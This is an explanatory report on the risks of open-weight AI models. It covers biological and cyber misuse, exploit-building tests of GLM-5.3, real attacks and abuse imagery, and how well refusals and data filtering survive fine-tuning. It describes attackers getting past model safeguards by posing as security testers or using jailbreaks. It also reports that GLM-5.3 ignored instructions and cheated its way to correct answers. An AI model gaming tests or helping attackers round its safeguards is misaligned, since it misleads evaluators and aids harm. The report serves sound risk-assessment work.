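The gap in general ability looks stable. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, but the first figure covers almost three years and the second only five months. The corresponding change from 7 to 8 points is within the margin of error. Raschka's lags don't show a trend either. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest of the five in 2026, but Llama 3.1 was nearly as close to the frontier in 2024.

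Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to measuring the whole period with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. They argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but open models may have become much more useful while staying the same number of months behind. But when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office in October 2026, the open-weight ones struggled even with clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, which the best closed models did fairly well.

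In hacking, the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 and has probably been steady since. AISI's figures for the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, and GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind at release, within the newer range. By late August, GLM-5.3 had come close to repeating the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, though AISI had warned that open models might not. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the two models are also only 5 points apart on Epoch's index. By October the best closed models had reached 171 points, 11 more than GLM-5.3.

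There is no series of measurements to show a trend for other abilities. Open models trailed by about seven months in Epoch's September 2026 test of visual and spatial reasoning, which used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. CAISI's PortBench result suggests a lag of more than four months in software engineering, because GLM-5.2 had not matched Opus 4.6. The usual mathematics tests are too easy to show any gap.

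The lag also depends on which open models a user is willing to run. On 3 December 2026, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. An organisation that rules out Chinese models would therefore be about three months further behind.

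## How much does a single release add to the risk of misuse?

Publishing one more open-weight model adds little to the risk of misuse if attackers can already download another that is just as useful to them. OpenAI concluded this about gpt-oss in 2025, after testing how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Open-weight models have become much more capable since then, so the conclusion may not hold for the newest ones. The small increases in risk from many releases can also add up to a large one.

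### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the existing danger. The steps come from threat modelling, a method computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The table applies the steps to biological misuse.

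| Step | Question | For biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | A novice copying a known pathogen, or a trained team designing a new one |
| Existing risk | How great is the danger without open models? | Papers and websites already contain much of the information |
| Existing defences | What already stands in an attacker's way? | Controls on materials and equipment, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
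| Added risk | What could attackers do with the model that they couldn't do before? | Trials comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet |
| Ease of defending | Could society adapt? | Wider DNA screening, earlier detection of outbreaks, better vaccines |
| Assumptions | What does the estimate take for granted? | That test scores reflect what people could do in a laboratory |

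The estimate of added risk depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A model may add a lot compared with a web search, less compared with a closed model whose filters block some requests, and nothing compared with an equally capable model that anyone can download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Zhang also wants developers to specify the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This matters because advice that would greatly help a novice may be useless to a virologist.

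Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. One was a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues, which showed that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It didn't establish how great the risk was without such models, and Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the information was already on the internet. Two experiments from early 2024 found that a language model didn't significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with the internet alone. Still, the six incomplete studies left the risk unmeasured, so their gaps aren't evidence that it is small.

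Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete assessment wouldn't settle whether to publish a model, because their framework doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits.

### Information and physical barriers

Some critics think that people worried about biological weapons give too much weight to what a model can write. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, a commentary for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, Frank argues, for example, that the real obstacles to making such weapons are hands-on expertise, access to a laboratory, materials and equipment, procurement controls, and DNA screening. Frank adds that closed models can give much of the same written help, and concludes that Congress should strengthen biosecurity directly and leave open models alone.

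Physical barriers do keep the overall risk down, but they don't make information irrelevant, because several steps have to succeed in a row. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 20% chance of making a workable plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of success in the laboratory:

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

A model that doubles the chance of a workable plan raises the total risk to 2 in 1,000. If its advice also doubles the chance of success in the laboratory, the total reaches 4 in 1,000. Stricter controls that cut the chance of getting the materials from 10% to 1% would bring it down to 0.4 in 1,000. Frank may therefore be right that better biosecurity would achieve more than restricting models, but a model's help would still multiply the remaining risk, in this example by four.

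The main uncertainty is how much models help with laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts in a test of troubleshooting virology procedures. In a recent trial, models without safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that resemble steps towards acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they had few participants and used weaker models. Researchers can't easily test this directly, because helping people make an actual weapon could break national security laws and international treaties.

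Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put numbers on misuse with a simple formula:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The added risk is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for a public API and can be higher for open weights, which people can copy and alter. They calculated illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a numerical threshold.

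### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Testing an open-weight model only in its released form can understate the risk, because an attacker can change the model afterwards. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore estimated the worst an adversary could achieve by fine-tuning the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the adversary was technically skilled and had specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and gave it access to a web browser.

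They compared the result with three open-weight models: Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. They also compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it had already judged o3 to be below that level.

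| Test | Subject | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | one point higher | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | lower | slightly above R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | lower | about level with all three |
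| TroubleshootingBench | errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | lower | clearly higher |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the expert score only on the long written answers. It fell short of strong experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, which is probably closer to the practical work an attacker would have to do. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four tests of its own, and on average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

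OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gave two reasons why these results supported release. The first was that the company's Safety Advisory Group had concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, even after fine-tuning. The second was that on most of the biological tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned version, so releasing gpt-oss would not significantly improve on what people could already download.

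If anything, the comparison with other open-weight models overstated the relative risk of gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models for misuse. An attacker could probably have got more out of those models than their scores suggest. But the team used a fairly small set of training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might do better with gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI was also judging its own product, so it asked SecureBio, the evaluation nonprofit METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

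The timing of the release also affected the result. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, which generally did worse than fine-tuned gpt-oss in SecureBio's assessment. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and both were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had published the same model two months earlier, its marginal risk would probably have been higher.

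### Stronger open models since 2025

OpenAI's finding still applies to gpt-oss, but other open-weight models have since become better at biology. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, with 12 others, including gpt-oss-120b. One test had 200 questions on molecular biology, each with four to ten statements. A model got credit only if it picked every correct statement and no incorrect one, so random guessing would succeed on at most about one question in 16. A score of 33% is enough to beat the median expert.

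All 13 models passed that mark. Kimi K3 scored 59.3% and Qwen3.8-Max 59%, while the other 11 scored 52.3% or less. K3 was therefore at least 7 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. Beam came eighth with 48.5%.

Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam's score is consistent with that rating. But the similar models now include K3, whereas OpenAI could compare gpt-oss only with K2 and others of that generation. A standard based on marginal risk therefore allows developers to release more capable models in 2026 than it did in 2025.

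The molecular biology test covers routine laboratory knowledge, and Reflection AI ran the models without tools, so the scores are not worst-case estimates like OpenAI's. Biosecurity tests are often small or narrow, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a broader one.

Closed models give more reason for concern. Bengio and colleagues report that several major developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI, for example, treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic also couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

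The open-weight GLM-5.3 scores 10 points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. If biological ability has risen in step with general ability, anyone can now download a model at or above the level that OpenAI treated as High, without OpenAI's filters. People can get around some of the filters on closed models too, so the difference between open and closed models is smaller than it looks, but the marginal risk of K3 or GLM-5.3 could be considerably larger than that of gpt-oss.

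### How small increases add up

The main objection to judging each release by its marginal risk is that small increases "can compound over time into substantial increases in total risk", as Bengio and colleagues put it, even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the level the previous one left behind:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

If each release raises the risk of misuse by 5% over the level before it, the total risk is 63% higher than at the start after ten releases and more than twice as high after fifteen. A rule that allowed an increase of 5% over the original level would stop the second release, but one that allowed 5% over the latest models would let all of them through.

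Small increases are also hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues warn that some tests have a margin of error of several percentage points, so each developer could honestly report no significant advance while open-weight models kept improving. They recommend also considering the absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, agree that small increases can compound and ask developers to review their threshold for release periodically. Z.ai co-wrote that framework with the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI.

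The risk compounds only if each release lets attackers do something new. If seven of the ten models only match what is already available, the other three raise the risk by about 16%. Beam is probably one of the seven, at least in molecular biology. Better DNA screening and disease surveillance may also reduce the risk. If they cut it by 5% after every release, each round would multiply the risk by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and after ten rounds it would be about 2.5% lower than at the start.

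### If one developer holds back

A developer can argue that withholding its model changes little if others publish similar ones. Frank similarly argues that foreign open models would remain available even if the US restricted its own developers.

Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max at most five weeks after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out, and the two models had almost the same score on Reflection AI's molecular biology test. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, people would have had to wait only that long for an open-weight model that was about as good on this test. Suppose K3 raised the yearly risk of misuse by 5%. Withholding it would have avoided that increase for at most five weeks, or about 0.5% of one year's risk.

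This reply assumes that Alibaba would have published its model anyway, but Alibaba may have opened its Max line partly because K3 was already out. If one release encourages others, a developer that holds back prevents more risk than its own model would have added. The reply is also weak for a developer with a long lead, because nobody else would soon publish an equally capable model.

Every developer can make the same argument. If they all act on it, the risk in the example rises by the full 63%, even though each may be right that holding back alone would have achieved little. The argument therefore works best for a single company whose rivals are about to publish similar models. The cumulative objection matters more to governments, or to developers acting together, because they can influence many releases at once. But a government can influence only the developers it controls, so an American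 restriction on publishing weights would not have stopped Moonshot or Alibaba.

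## What do tests and incidents show about harm done with open weights?

In tests in the autumn of 2026, an open-weight model built working attacks on an up-to-date web browser for about $1,000 each. Investigators have publicly traced few real attacks to open-weight models, and those attributions involve a good deal of guesswork. The recorded harm from image models is much clearer. Offenders have used them since at least 2023 to make sexual abuse imagery of children.

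### Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use, and published the model's results on several tests. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger each of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can go on to build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack. ExploitGym has 869 tasks involving ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system.

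| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | – | 84.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved | 29 | 105 | 216 | 181 (Fable 5) |

The first two rows come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and the third from *GLM-5.3* by the Italian firm noze. GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead on CyberGym amounts to about 11 tasks out of 1,507, a difference that chance alone could produce. It trails by a wide margin on the other two tests, which involve building attacks.

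Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, which apparently also doubled its ExploitBench score for exploiting them, though Z.ai had not intended this. A developer that wants only a tool for defenders may therefore get one that attackers can also use.

### Outside tests

Other testers broadly confirmed Z.ai's account. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In September, CAISI had rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

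In a report of 29 September, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Argentine hosting company Donweb. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. The two models' ExploitBench scores, which CAISI and Z.ai measured separately, are also within three points of each other.

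Anthropic also tested whether GLM-5.3 would refuse to help an attacker. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells those Claude models and chose the techniques, so the comparison deserves some caution. The finding about GLM-5.3 alone is easier to accept, because Epoch AI met no refusals when it used the model to attack Firefox.

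The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. The model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting an attack as completed after one success is generous, and it shows little about how often the attack would work. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored its instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it reached some correct answers by cheating. A test that checks only the final answer can therefore overstate the model's skill.

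### Epoch's Firefox study

Epoch AI's study came closer to a real attack because its targets were current versions of Firefox, a browser with 200 million users. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so when it repairs a vulnerability, the repair appears in the published code before the update reaches users. During this interval, which security specialists call the patch gap, anyone who reads the code can work out what was wrong.

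In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the gap. They used the six versions of Firefox Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the release date. To succeed, it had to build a web page that took a file from any visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

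GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The team told the model that the work was a security exercise, and a real attacker could do the same. No provider, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

An attacker starting from nothing would have paid more than $1,000. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, or about $17,000 for each of the six successes. Much of that money went into building a realistic offline test environment. Later attacks would be cheaper because the preparation only has to be done once.

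The six results were also less independent than they look, because all the attacks on the most recent versions combined a published fix with the same second flaw, which was not yet public. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. GLM-5.3 failed in all its attempts against Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on those as well. A criminal would still have to bring victims to the page and avoid detection.

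Closed models could do similar work a few months earlier. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches in June 2026, and the model turned 8 of them into working exploits in about 12 hours. This doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model, because Anthropic assigned the patches one at a time and counted each failure, whereas GLM-5.3 needed only one successful route into each version. But Anthropic's test was simpler in that it used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, not the whole browser.

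Both studies suggest that software makers have less time than they used to for getting fixes to users. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. The Firefox patches they studied were public for a median of 19 days before release. Mozilla now issues updates weekly, but an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit could still have five days to use it. Ament and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them.

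### The attack on Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that a team of AI agents had stolen data from an unnamed Asian government. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a day later that Taiwan had been attacked, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The attack took place in early July.

Dream had found the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the system attacked in 12 waves over roughly four days, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets or methods. It mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reported that the attackers then moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety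 agency and at least seven energy companies. Neither Dream nor the ministry said who was responsible.

News reports described the attackers' tools as open source, which could be misread to mean that the language model had open weights. The attackers built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source agent programs. An agent program carries out commands and keeps track of a task, but it sends prompts to a separate language model, which can be open-weight or closed. It is unclear which model the attackers used, so the case shows what AI agents can do to a government but provides little evidence about open weights. The attackers can't have run a private copy of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai didn't publish its weights until late August.

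The evidence about DeepSeek is better. Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state-sponsored hackers mostly use its models, which are cheap to run and refuse fewer malicious requests, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter summarising a Bloomberg report of 24 August. The hackers could now launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Some groups had also used Claude Code and ChatGPT successfully.

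This suggests that open-weight models contribute to real attacks. But DeepSeek also sells access through its own API, and the summary doesn't show how many of the hackers ran private copies. More attempts also don't necessarily mean more damage, since many attempts fail.

### What a closed developer can see

The best-documented attack using an AI model involved a closed one. In September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including financial firms and government agencies. They got around the model's safeguards by pretending to test security for a legitimate company. According to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*, the AI did 80–90% of the work without direct human control, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Some experts thought Anthropic had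 exaggerated, including Michal Wozniak, who called the campaign advanced automation.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it traced the accounts involved, banned them and warned affected organisations. Its safeguards hadn't prevented the attack, but it was able to use its records to cut off the attackers and reconstruct what they had done. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own servers, its developer would have had no records to examine and no accounts to ban.

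Soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who use a closed model risk exposure. They may open fake accounts and trick the model into helping, but the developer keeps logs, and anyone who later discovers the attack can use them to learn its methods and targets. Saxe thinks this risk had discouraged attackers from making full use of AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed it because the model was good enough for long hacking tasks and could run privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere". He expected criminals to start selling access to such models, much as they already sell malware.

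Saxe's argument is strongest for well-funded groups that can buy and run their own servers. Others have to rent servers, which leaves a payment record, or use a commercial host, which can log requests as developers of closed models do. Logs deter only attackers who expect somebody to read them. Epoch's team attacked Firefox through commercial providers without being stopped, and some Chinese state hackers kept using Claude Code and ChatGPT despite the risk of exposure. Observation is an advantage of closed models, but Saxe probably overstates how much it held attackers back.

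Saxe thinks attackers will get capable agents in any case, so defenders should get the best models first, including closed ones such as Mythos. He doesn't conclude that governments should ban open weights.

### Sexual abuse imagery

Harm is easier to document with image models because a generated picture of child abuse is itself illegal, so an analyst who finds one doesn't have to reconstruct an attack to establish that someone has committed a crime.

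In autumn 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 of them broke British law. Some showed real child victims of past abuse in new scenes generated by a model.

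The forum's users mainly discussed Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator with a removable nudity filter. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make as many images as they liked offline, without being detected. Offenders also exchanged versions they had fine-tuned for this purpose. The main closed image generators of the time blocked such requests, so in this case open weights very probably added a great deal to what offenders could do.

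AI-generated abuse videos followed. The IWF confirmed 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, and it put about two thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law. These figures include only the videos analysts found, and they aren't broken down by the model used. Better video models of every kind came out in those two years, so the increase can't all be attributed to open weights.

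Closed models can also produce this material when their developers' filters are weak. In January 2026 the IWF found sexualised images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok, xAI's closed model. Unlike the developers of Stable Diffusion, xAI could still tighten the filters afterwards.

In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports from technology companies, received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images in data it had gathered for training AI. The 2025 total is therefore a very poor measure of how many images people generated with open or closed models.

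### Finding flaws before attackers do

Models that find vulnerabilities also help the people who fix them. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it opened a public register of flaws found with its models. The register listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them rated high or critical. The flaws affected operating systems, browser engines and network software, and some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

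As of 18 August, 53 of these findings were public and the other 2,383 were under embargo, noze reported. Embargoes are normal practice because they give maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but outsiders had to trust Z.ai and its partners for about 98% of the list. One partner, the security firm Clouditera, had submitted 1,364 of the findings, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University had submitted another 325. The register therefore records what security teams found with a model's help, and a less experienced user might find much less.

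The list is also weak evidence for publishing weights, because Z.ai's partners compiled it before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Defenders can also do this work with closed models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Open weights can help defenders who aren't selected. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Axios reported that the company offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. A maintainer with a private copy of the model can look for flaws without applying to anyone or sending unpublished code to another company.

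Defenders also need help during an attack, when the material they have to analyse looks malicious to a filter. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a single documented example. The company's questions set off closed models' security filters, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), so it turned to its private copy of GLM-5.2.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how fast software makers can act. Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has repaired it and they have installed the update, and the Firefox study shows that the repair can guide an attacker in the meantime. Large projects with paid staff and automatic updates are in the best position. A volunteer who suddenly receives 50 valid reports may need months to deal with them, and many medical devices and industrial machines rarely get updates. Epoch's team declined to say which side open-weight models would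 favour overall.

### What missing reports can show

By 6 October 2026, nearly six weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, took this as a reason to doubt calls to ban open models, according to *GLM-5.3* by Donweb.

It is difficult to attribute an attack to a particular model. Stolen passwords and malicious code don't normally show which model was used. Investigators usually have to find the attackers' own files, as Dream did in the Taiwan case, or get records from the company that ran the model. If attackers run their own copy, the model's developer has no such records. Attackers may also switch between models, and even when investigators confirm that a model was used, the attack might have succeeded without it.

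Public records are therefore likely to make closed models look worse than open ones. If hackers used Claude and a private copy of GLM-5.3 equally often, Anthropic could detect and publish some of the Claude cases, while Z.ai would have nothing to publish about the GLM-5.3 cases.

Six weeks is also a short time. The Taiwan attack became public five to six weeks after it happened, and Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of the 2025 campaign, although it had the logs. Suppose that each serious attack with GLM-5.3 had a 5% chance of being discovered, linked to the model and made public by 6 October:

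chance of no report after 10 attacks = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

chance of no report after 100 attacks = 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

On these invented numbers, the lack of reports would be unsurprising if there had been ten attacks, but it would nearly rule out a hundred. Lambert's observation is therefore reasonable evidence against a sudden wave of serious attacks, but not against a small number of careful ones. It is weakest as evidence about espionage, because a successful attacker may stay hidden for years. It is stronger for attacks that victims notice at once, such as ransomware that shuts down a hospital, although investigators could see the damage and still not know which model, if any, helped cause it.

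## Can safeguards survive once anyone can change the model?

Someone with a copy of the weights and enough time can probably get around any safeguard developers have tried so far, but some are much harder to get around than others. The most durable safeguard in published tests is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This has worked for small models in biology, but nobody has shown that it works for hacking.

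### What a download leaves behind

Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and by training the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only the service that runs them, so the training is the only one of these safeguards that comes with the downloaded weights.

A developer can publish a filter for others to install. Mistral, for example, released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that runs a customer chatbot has good reason to use such a filter, but an attacker can leave it out.

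A model's refusals are trained into its weights, but people can remove them with little expertise or money. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models without them. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so a law firm that trains a model on its own contracts may make it less safe without noticing.

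### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 had few refusals to remove. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

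The result of a safeguard test depends partly on which tasks are chosen. CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed" because the model helped develop exploits but blocked some other requests. Refusing every request isn't ideal either, as Hugging Face found during a break-in at the company.

Closed models also have weak refusals. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can correct their models for every user at once, while Z.ai can do this only for people who use its own service.

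### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the information needed to answer it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be safer if it had never learned that information. The team, which included researchers from EleutherAI and AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

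The researchers first drew up a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. The strictest filter discarded the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones for the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

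The team then tested the models with questions on subjects such as virology, chosen to indicate dangerous knowledge without being harmful themselves. A model could beat random guessing on the original multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss in other subjects.

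Next, the team tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), more than ten times as long as models protected by other methods. This was a severe test by the field's standards, but it took only 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so a well-funded attacker could go much further.

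Another, easier way around the filter was to supply the missing information in the prompt. When the team included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. A filtered model with a search engine might therefore recover much of what it had missed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little, because a person could use the same search engine without it. This is only partly reassuring, since a model can also explain and combine what it finds. But a model that lacks knowledge of biology may, like a novice, be worse at searching for the right papers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they know of no direct test of this in large models.

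Filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole scientific field from the training data. Casper and colleagues note that filtering had little effect in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, though developers disclose too little about their filters to explain why results differ. Larger models may need more thorough filtering, because they can learn more from a few documents that slip through.

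Hacking is harder to filter out because the same knowledge helps people write and repair software. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking and coding both came from post-training, and Z.ai writes in the model card that the hacking skill "developed faster than we expected". A filter strict enough to prevent the hacking skill would probably have made GLM-5.3 worse at programming, the skill most customers pay for.

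### Training a model to resist changes

Other methods try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal processing. The two methods failed in different places:

| Attempt to get around the safeguard | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary text | Holds | Soon fails |
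| Fine-tuning on risky biology | Holds for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Supplying the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the answer | Fails | Fails |

Using both methods on one model protected it better overall, but the combination still failed when the team fine-tuned the model and also gave it the answer.

Tamper-resistance methods tend to perform worse in outside tests than their inventors claim. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but other researchers have usually broken the protection within several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues add that "unlearning" mostly obscures the knowledge it is supposed to delete from a finished model.

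O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert errors into scientific texts, then mixed the altered texts into the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that even wrong texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

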